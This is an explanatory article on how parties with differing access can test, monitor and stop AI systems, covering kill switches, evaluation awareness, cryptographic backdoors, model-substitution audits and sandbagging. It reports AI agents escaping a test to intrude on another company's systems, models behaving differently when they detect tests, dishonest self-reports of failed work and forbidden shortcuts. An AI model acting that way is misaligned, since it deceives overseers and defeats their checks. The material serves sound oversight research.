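# Controlling an AI without access to its weights, training or hardware

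## What each kind of access to an AI makes possible

Methods for overseeing or correcting an artificial intelligence (AI) differ in the access they require. Reading a model's internal activity requires the model itself or the help of a willing owner. Retraining it requires the power to change it, and switching it off requires control of the computers that run it. A company that builds an AI has all of this access to its own systems, at least at first. Many of those an AI can affect have none, such as a firm that finds another firm's AI running in its network, a business that rents a model, a regulator, or a rival government. Their options depend on which kinds of access they lack and who has them.

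### Models, weights and agents

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Most of this work is pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, or by rewarding some kinds of answer and penalising others.

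The costs of these stages differ greatly. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. A great many people who could not afford to build a leading model can therefore alter one once they have its weights.

After training, a model's weights are a file, which does nothing until somebody loads it onto processors and gives it an input. The model then computes an output, producing many intermediate numbers, called activations, most of which are not kept. The file and the running process are therefore separate things to control, and control of one does not bring control of the other. Ending the process leaves the file intact, so anyone who has it can start the model again. Having a copy of the file does not give control over a process that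 someone else has started from another copy.

An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions. An ordinary program connects them and runs in a loop. It sends the model a text containing the goal, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text that names an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the whole text back. The model only produces output, and it affects the world because a program acts on that output. The program and the model ordinarily run on servers operated by different firms, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law provides for halting dangerous machines.

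Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents. To qualify, an agent had to reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer. Nearly all relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the company offering an agent is often not the one that trained its model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots, so an agent's behaviour depends on its prompts, tools and surroundings as well as its model.

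### The parties

The developer trained the model, the host provides the machines that run it, and the operator sets it to work, usually by writing its instructions and granting it tools. A customer pays to use the result. An auditor examines the model on someone else's behalf, and a victim is harmed by what it does, perhaps without ever having exchanged a message with it. One company can fill several of these roles, and a hobbyist who downloads a model and runs it at home is both host and operator.

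*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how much the roles can differ. A financial advisory firm deploys an assistant supplied by another company. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, a change to the model, or a weak check on the transaction tool. It might also be prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction.

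The model's provider, the advisory firm and an outside regulator are investigating the same event in the same system, but with different access. The provider has the weights and the training data, so it can test for poisoning. The firm can match its logs against the prompts and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The regulator sees only the harmful outputs and must infer the rest, with much lower confidence.

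Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by what they can access, not by their office, because the same party may have different access in different incidents. This approach also suits questions of control. A regulator that has seized a server has more control over an AI than a developer whose weights have leaked. Titles also mislead people about who understands the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes chains in which several deployers stand between the developer and the user, and concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of how the system works, although people tend to assume that someone does.

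### The levels of access

A party with the least access sees only the AI's effects, such as the messages it sends, the traces it leaves in server logs, or missing money. Such a party cannot question the AI or reproduce an event, but it can still defend itself. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of an internal test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, as Perez recounts. It could do this without any control over the agents because it had full control of its own machines.

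Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing more. Anyone with a chatbot account has it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it typical of most current third-party evaluations. The term also covers broader arrangements. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count access as black-box even when evaluators may query versions from different points in training, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, or a model with its safety filters switched off. A member of the public gets one finished product and cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. The provider may also update the model without notice, so earlier test results may not apply to the current version. Researchers disagree about how much a black-box audit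 is worth. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and lists some advantages it has.

Partial access to internals lets a tester see some of the numbers behind an output. The most useful are probably the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The chance of missing it in *n* independent tries is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, so a tester who can only sample needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with the probabilities can calculate the answer's probability directly by multiplying together the probability of each of its tokens given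 the tokens before it. This works only for an answer that the tester has thought of, and a harmful idea can be phrased in many ways. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, which gives developers a reason to limit access to them.

Researchers call this level "grey-box" access, but they define the term differently, so "partial internals" is a safer phrase. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for a limited view of things like activations and probabilities. Charnock and colleagues include the ability to fine-tune the model on one's own data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a firm that deploys someone else's model, with no view of the model's internals.

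White-box access means being able to read all of a model's weights and internal activity. It includes gradients, which measure how the output would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. Auditors can have this access without having a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors run whatever analyses they like on the developer's own servers, through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. They also suggest having auditors work on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Under these arrangements, auditors might learn nearly everything about a model, but they could not run it elsewhere, alter it or pass it on, because doing so requires having the weights file.

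Retraining means changing the weights. Those who can retrain a model usually have its weights, but the levels of access are only roughly ordered, and OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface without giving them the weights. More importantly, retraining changes only the copy being retrained. An auditor can retrain a private copy to look for hidden abilities, but this doesn't change the version the public uses or a copy running in somebody's network. Correcting a deployed model requires the power to replace the version in use.

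Whoever runs the servers can end a process, cut its network connection or turn away particular users without understanding the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts its own model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A cloud company that only rents out the hardware may be limited to the crudest of these measures, but they can still stop the model.

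Access to documents about how a developer trained and deployed a model belongs on a separate scale from access to the model itself, because a person can have either without the other. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. It covers training data, source code, design decisions, deployment details and internal test results. This material helps an auditor trace a fault to its source and can show how the developer responded to its own findings. It also makes other kinds of access more useful. For example, a tester who knows the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message) can tell whether the model failed a question because it lacked the ability or because its instructions forbade an answer.

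Developers share anything from a list of excluded topics to a searchable dataset, and sometimes only an assurance. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI told METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could hardly check this without seeing those results. Outside evaluators are also limited by time. They had about a week with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

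### What the inside methods require

Sorted by the access they require, the usual methods for examining, correcting and stopping an AI look like this:

| Method | What it does | Access it requires | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Tries inputs and looks for bad outputs | Queries | Anyone with an account |
| Scoring of rare outputs | Calculates how likely a given output is | Output probabilities | Developer; some auditors |
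| Gradient-guided attack | Searches for inputs that make the model fail | Gradients, directly or through an interface | Developer; holders of the weights; a few auditors |
| Interpretability | Studies what the model represents and how it computes | Weights and internal activity | Developer; holders of the weights; a few auditors |
| Fine-tuning | Changes behaviour by further training | Power to change the weights | Developer; holders of the weights, for their own copy |
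| Update of a deployed model | Replaces a faulty version | Control of every copy in use | Developer, if it hosts the model |
| Monitored deployment | Checks or blocks actions before they take effect | A place between the model and its actions | Host or operator |
| Revocation of tools and credentials | Removes the agent's means of acting | Control of its accounts and permissions | Operator |
| Shutdown | Ends the running process | Control of the process or its machines | Host; operator, for its own program |
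| Review of development | Traces faults to data and decisions | Documents, data and code | Developer; some auditors and regulators |

Interpretability is the clearest example of a method that a tester cannot replace with more queries. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' biases. A tester with only queries can tell the model that the user is conservative in some conversations and liberal in others, then compare the answers. A tester who can see the model's activations can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably holds no usable record of the user's politics, which is better evidence against political sycophancy than many even-handed replies. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques are still imperfect, and a failed search for information does not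 prove its absence.

A program can follow a model's gradients step by step towards an input that breaks the model. Outsiders who lack a model's weights can sometimes use another model's weights to find such inputs. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on an openly available model, and researchers then found that they also worked on the closed ones.

Fine-tuning can remove bad behaviour or bring it back. Casper and colleagues cite work in which researchers almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models by training the models on a small number of harmful examples. The access needed to correct a model this way is also enough to corrupt it, which is one reason developers guard weights closely and rarely give outside parties the chance to help. Monitored deployment, in which people or other software check a model's actions before they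 take effect, requires the ability to intercept those actions, which outside parties seldom have.

Shutdown requires only control of the running process, which makes it seem the simplest method, but an agent is seldom one process on one machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that no actual red button exists, because powerful AI systems run across many computers. The kill switches that companies sell tend to be narrower. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent uses. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. The product is for operators, so a victim of somebody else's agent can't use it to stop that agent.

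*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) draws the distinction that matters most for outsiders, between internal and external kill switches. An internal kill switch changes the agent itself, through its weights, system prompt, training or serving software, so it requires privileged access. An external kill switch is a signal in the agent's surroundings, such as a passage on a web page or in a tool's output, that is meant to make the agent stop. Anyone who controls something the agent reads can use one, but it works only if the agent reads the signal and complies. A host that ends the agent's process can stop it regardless of what the model would have done next.

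### Divided access

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent, and no single party controls them all. The model's provider can stop the model from generating output, or stop the servers that answer requests. The operator can cut off the agent's program from a tool. The operator or a cloud company can shut down the server that runs the program. Chip makers and regulators have some influence over the processors, but export controls, the main instrument at present, only restrict who may acquire chips and can't stop one that is already running. A utility or a data centre controls the electricity.

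None of these ways of halting an agent is complete. If the provider stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the operator blocks one tool, the program may retry or take another route. Somebody can restart a stopped program on a new server, and the model keeps answering everyone else who calls it. Cutting the power does not undo the agent's earlier messages, payments and database changes, and it may destroy logs that investigators would want.

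Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI that is doing harm, by having two language models from rival laboratories code some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Nobody stopped the AI in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, and the harm was informational or economic, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional, because somebody had a practical means of intervening but no clear authority to use it. With agents and with physical harm, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. The percentages are rough because public reports are an uneven sample and the coders were AI models. The finding about agents is consistent with a system whose off-switches are spread among several firms.

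Nothing else a developer can do changes access as much as publishing the weights, which lets anybody with enough hardware download and run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can roll back all the existing copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model from their listings, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find another source or use a stored copy. The developer loses all the powers of a host over each downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, and the new holder can strip out safety measures, build the model into an agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

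The developer can hardly monitor these copies either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints that let investigators trace an altered model to its source, but both are harder to maintain once other people have the weights. The developer still has the documentation, the training data and its own original copy, so it can provide a lot of information about a stray copy, but it has no means of stopping it.

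A developer can cut off all access to a model it hosts, but not to one whose weights other people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages up to July 1.

Yet a developer that keeps its weights private may still not know what its model is doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) concerns a missile strike on February 28, 2026 that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. United States Central Command was using Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir that runs Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to propose and rank targets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company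 lacked access and that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also believed that the military had respected Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web finds the two statements hard to reconcile, and the criticism is fair, since a company that cannot see how a customer used its model cannot confirm that the customer followed the rules. Whether Claude had any part in the strike remains unknown. Anthropic had trained the model and written the policy for its use, but it lacked the operator's records.

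### Four situations

Outside parties meet this problem in several forms, and four of them cover most of the ground.

In the mildest case, a company rents a model, or an agent that contains one, and comes to distrust it. The company can query the AI as often as it likes, read its own logs, and withdraw any tool or password it granted. It cannot inspect the weights, and it may not notice when the provider replaces the model. But it knows who the provider is, has a contract, and can stop using the service.

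Until an intruding AI is traced to its developer, the victim can only observe the AI's effects and use its own defences. Attribution means establishing which AI, and which people or organisation behind it, caused an action. If attribution succeeds, the victim can go to whoever holds the internal controls, or to a court that can give them orders. For example, OpenAI traced the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems to its own agents four days later, and from then on a party with inside access knew it was responsible.

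When a government, or a company under its protection, builds or runs an AI that other countries regard as dangerous, those countries may easily identify who is responsible, but knowing this may not resolve the problem. The people with full inside access do not want to use it as the other countries would wish. Foreign governments may be unable to query the system at all, and their courts have no power over its developer. They may have some influence over the chips and other supplies that the project buys abroad, and they have a counterpart they can negotiate with or threaten.

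The runaway copy with no owner lacks even that counterpart. It is a rogue AI, one that acts outside the control of its developer, host and operator, and it might start from published weights, stolen weights or a system that copied itself out of a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, found no confirmed public case of weight theft and judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. The events of July 2026 cast some doubt on the second judgement, although breaking out of a test falls far short of surviving indefinitely without an owner. If the runaway began as an open-weight model, outsiders can learn a good deal about it by downloading and studying the same weights, but this gives them no control over the runaway copy. That copy still has to run on somebody's machines, and the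 owner of those machines, who may not know it is there, could be the only person able to switch it off.

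## Testing an AI that can only be queried

How much an outsider can learn by querying a model depends partly on probability and partly on whether the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

### What a clean run of queries proves

The earlier calculation for a one-in-10,000 answer generalises. If a model does something harmful, such as giving dangerous medical advice, in a fraction *p* of its uses, then the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent queries, drawn at random from all its uses, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A thousand queries have only a 63% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 uses.

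Often a tester has seen no bad behaviour in *n* queries and wants to know how common it could still be. The usual approach is to find the rate *p* at which all *n* queries would be free of it only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

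After 10,000 queries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that allows up to 30,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure, the tester would need 300 million clean queries, three times the number of uses. Queries are therefore much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones, which matters most where a single failure would be a disaster.

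This bound holds only if the test queries resemble real use and the provider does not change the model afterwards. The grader must also recognise bad outputs. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The queries must be independent too, and a tester may learn little more from a thousand near-copies of one scenario than from a handful. The rule does not apply to red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model fail. One success proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful search does not give a failure rate, because the inputs were not a random sample.

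### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three bounds how often a model misbehaves during testing. This bound applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way as it did in testing, and current models can often tell testing from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from safety and ability tests and which came from real use. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-model families. The paper did not examine whether any model hid its ability to spot tests, which would lower its score. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning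 to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

A model can recognise a test without saying so. Britain's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research, and Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. The institute found no sabotage. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. An outsider who searched the transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less able to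 recognise tests.

A tester can roughly estimate how much recognition weakens the results. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of tests and behaves well in those. Misbehaviour then appears in testing at the rate *p*(1 − *r*), and *n* clean queries bound *p* at about 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). When the institute asked, Opus 4.6 identified a single interaction as a test 45.5% of the time. If it had behaved well every time it did so, the upper bound of 30,000 cases in the example above would rise to 55,000, which is still informative. At 99% recognition the bound would be 3 million, and if the model recognised every test there would be no bound.

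An outside tester does not know *r*, which is probably highest in the situations that matter most, because extreme scenarios are hard to stage convincingly. Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model had often said that it was being tested and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). Apollo Research, an outside testing group, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 for much the same reason.

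The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look more dangerous than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test didn't significantly change the results, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

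A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also be compatible with OpenAI's result, since the added line describes what the benchmark measures as well as disclosing that the task is part of one. But a customer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold.

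Recognizing a test can also distort measurements of a model's ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was being tested on finding obscure information on the web, worked out which test it was taking, and decrypted the answers. Because recognition can make results too high or too low, an outsider cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment.

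Developers can better detect whether a model recognises a test because they can examine its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading this activity in six models could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Anthropic also looks for cases where awareness of a test affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic published little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. Without that information, an outside reader cannot tell how far to discount the rest of the audit.

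An outsider can examine past use instead of staging a test. A company that already uses a model has a record of its real requests and the model's answers, and a random sample of that record satisfies the assumptions of the rule of three much better than invented prompts do. The record covers only the company's past uses of the model, and any harm it reveals has already happened.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

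A dishonest developer can make testing harder by deliberately hiding behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the contractor sells applicants a way to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan.

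"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a contractor can use digital signatures to build such a backdoor into any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. The contractor adds a signature check to a normally trained model. If a few inconspicuous parts of the input form a valid signature on the rest, the model gives the answer the contractor wants. Otherwise it answers as before.

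A tester who found an input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ would have found a valid signature without the secret key. A secure signature scheme makes such forgery computationally infeasible, so no efficient tester can find even one such input, however it chooses its queries and even if it can query the honest model for comparison. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either.

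The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. It also assumes that whoever trained the model intended to deceive, and that the tester can only query the model and has realistic computing power, since unlimited power would be enough to forge signatures. The proof concerns classifiers, but a signature check does not depend on what else the model does, so there is little reason to think a language model would be immune. The theorem does not show how many deployed models contain a backdoor, if any do.

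This is consistent with the rule of three. Triggers almost never occur in ordinary inputs, so *p* is close to zero and the bound is correct. But the harm comes from someone who chooses the input deliberately, and a low average rate over ordinary use does not prevent that.

Even a tester with the full model and its training data may be unable to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how a contractor can plant such a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network, under further assumptions from cryptography. The contractor trains the model as instructed and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

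The more recent *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the danger is smaller when attackers can influence a model only through the labels on the training examples they supply. If the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this, as every backdoor that worked was recoverable. The result offers some reassurance about strangers who slip bad data into a training set, provided that the defender can obtain examples of the trigger. It does not cover a developer who writes the mechanism into the weights, and it does not help a party that can only send queries.

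A user can sometimes defend against a trigger from outside by adding random noise to each input before submitting it, which tends to spoil a trigger that depends on exact details. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the user must know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, and enough noise to defeat every trigger could make the model useless.

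### Whether an audit needs more than queries

Casper and colleagues, whose proposals for auditors' access were described in the previous section, give five arguments against relying on queries. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss unusual failures such as backdoors. They cannot study components separately, such as a model without its safety filter. Their choice of questions can mislead them, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers without correcting the underlying fault. Explanations of a model's decisions are often unreliable when they are based only on inputs and outputs. Finally, an auditor who finds a fault through queries can say little about how to repair it.

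mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional auditor of algorithms, answers each point. The auditor does not guess at inputs but uses all the historical data available, to see how a system treated actual people. Finding the faulty component, in this view, is a job for engineers, and an auditor who was also paid to make repairs would have an incentive to find faults that are easy to repair. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its reasoning does not matter. Explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense", so an auditor should measure harm instead.

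The auditor is right about a large class of questions, those about outcomes. To find out whether a hospital's software gives black patients worse care than white patients, a complete record of its decisions is more useful than a study of its weights. A regulator can act on the finding without knowing the cause. Past records also avoid the problem of a system recognizing that it is being tested, because it made those decisions in real use.

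But the companies in these audits supply those records, either voluntarily or because a regulator makes them, and an ordinary user with a chatbot account doesn't get them. By the definitions in the previous section, the auditor is defending more than black-box access.

Casper and colleagues have the stronger case where there is no relevant record. Past use shows little about what a model will do with new tools, whether it has a dangerous ability nobody has yet asked it to use, or how it responds to an attacker. A system's reasoning can be ignored so long as it keeps passing its tests only if it would behave the same way outside them. That is a reasonable assumption for a program that scores loan applications, but much less so for a model that can recognise a test. Auditors also need to know the cause of a failure when they are judging whether a repair will hold.

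An outside party can often use inputs, outputs and good records to establish that an AI is causing a common kind of harm, but cannot use them to rule out rare, hidden or future failures.

### Checking which model is answering

Queries can sometimes show whether a provider is supplying the model it advertises. A dishonest provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, and no single answer will reveal the substitution.

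There is evidence that some resellers do not supply the model they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the three resellers they tested. They also checked 24 of the resellers' model offerings with a fingerprinting tool, which sends specially designed questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model suggests substitution but does not prove it. A pass is no guarantee either,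 since the reseller can switch models the next day.

A more formal approach is to compare answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether the two sets of answers differ more than two samples from one model normally would. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes one answer from the service for each prompt and ranks it among many answers from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The prompts must look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that detects the audit can send those requests to the genuine model, much as a model that recognizes a test can change its behavior.

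Testing is harder because honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. They may also penalise repetition or add their own system prompt. An auditor who ignores these differences will accuse honest providers, but allowing for all of them may make the test too lenient to catch any dishonest ones.

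Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two effects. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model. For each token, the auditor calculates its surprisal, *s*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the local model gave it, along with the average surprisal *H* and the variance σ² that the model predicts at that point. The whole answer then gets the score

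*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

An answer that the advertised model wrote should score near zero, and few should score above 3. Different settings shift the scores of all 200 answers together, so the auditor chooses the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. Substitution affects only some of the answers, and their scores stay high after this adjustment. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than an honest provider would produce. To set that limit, the auditor simulates honest providers with 16 to 19 combinations of settings and uses the most lenient result.

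Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest services offering two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request, with a median of 99%. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Their adapted versions of the two earlier tests, with the same allowance for honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions tried. The researchers made the mixtures themselves, so the results do not show how well the test would work against a provider trying to evade it.

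The test works poorly when the substitute is a close relative of the real model. In the worst case, the substitute was the previous version of Qwen, served by its own developer and giving long answers. The test caught at most 7% of these substitutions, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt. The larger limitation is that the auditor needs the weights of the advertised model. A customer can therefore use the test to check a reseller of an open-weight model, but not to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic has quietly changed a closed one. For closed models, the main options are fingerprints and repeated comparison with the official service.

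### Catching lies and deliberate underperformance

A tester who sees only a model's outputs needs an independent way to know the truth in order to catch the model lying. The simplest design gives the model a task with known facts and asks it to report on them. Anthropic has done this by having its models summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, 65.2% of summaries by the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 were dishonest, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was also more likely to present a real bug as a design decision, which a grader looking for plain falsehoods might miss. An outsider with access to the models could run the same kind of test, although a model that recognised the test might be more honest than usual.

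The same principle works without a staged test when an agent leaves a record of its actions. In the experiments with Fable 5.2, peralice at first thought that the grading software had wrongly flagged the model for cheating, because the model's account of its solutions looked innocent. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference changed what the solution did. An operator who keeps an agent's code, commands and tool results can check the agent's account against them, but the agent's victims usually have only fragments of that record.

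Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to catch because there is no false statement to check. To find out whether a low score reflects the limit of the model's ability, the tester can repeat the task under different conditions, such as with a different stated purpose or more attempts. A much higher score under any of them shows that the first score was not the limit, although the first might have been low because of a badly worded prompt rather than an attempt to deceive. If every score is low, the model may lack the ability or may be hiding it throughout, and the tester cannot determine which by running more queries of the same kind.

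Professional testers ask for more than a model's answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) summarises an assessment of GPT-5 in which METR used an AI to review the reasoning the model produced before answering. This review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also revealed many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about whether anything could make the results misleading, which an ordinary customer has no way to get.

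### Access by agreement

An outsider's remaining option is to ask the developer for more access and information. The most extensive example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, including ones the public could not use, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was progressing.

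METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. Nobody could have reached this conclusion by querying public products, because it depends on unreleased models and each company's internal safeguards.

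The terms favoured the companies. Any company could have withdrawn, without the public being told, at any time before it approved the use of its information. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations affected its judgement. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to block the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

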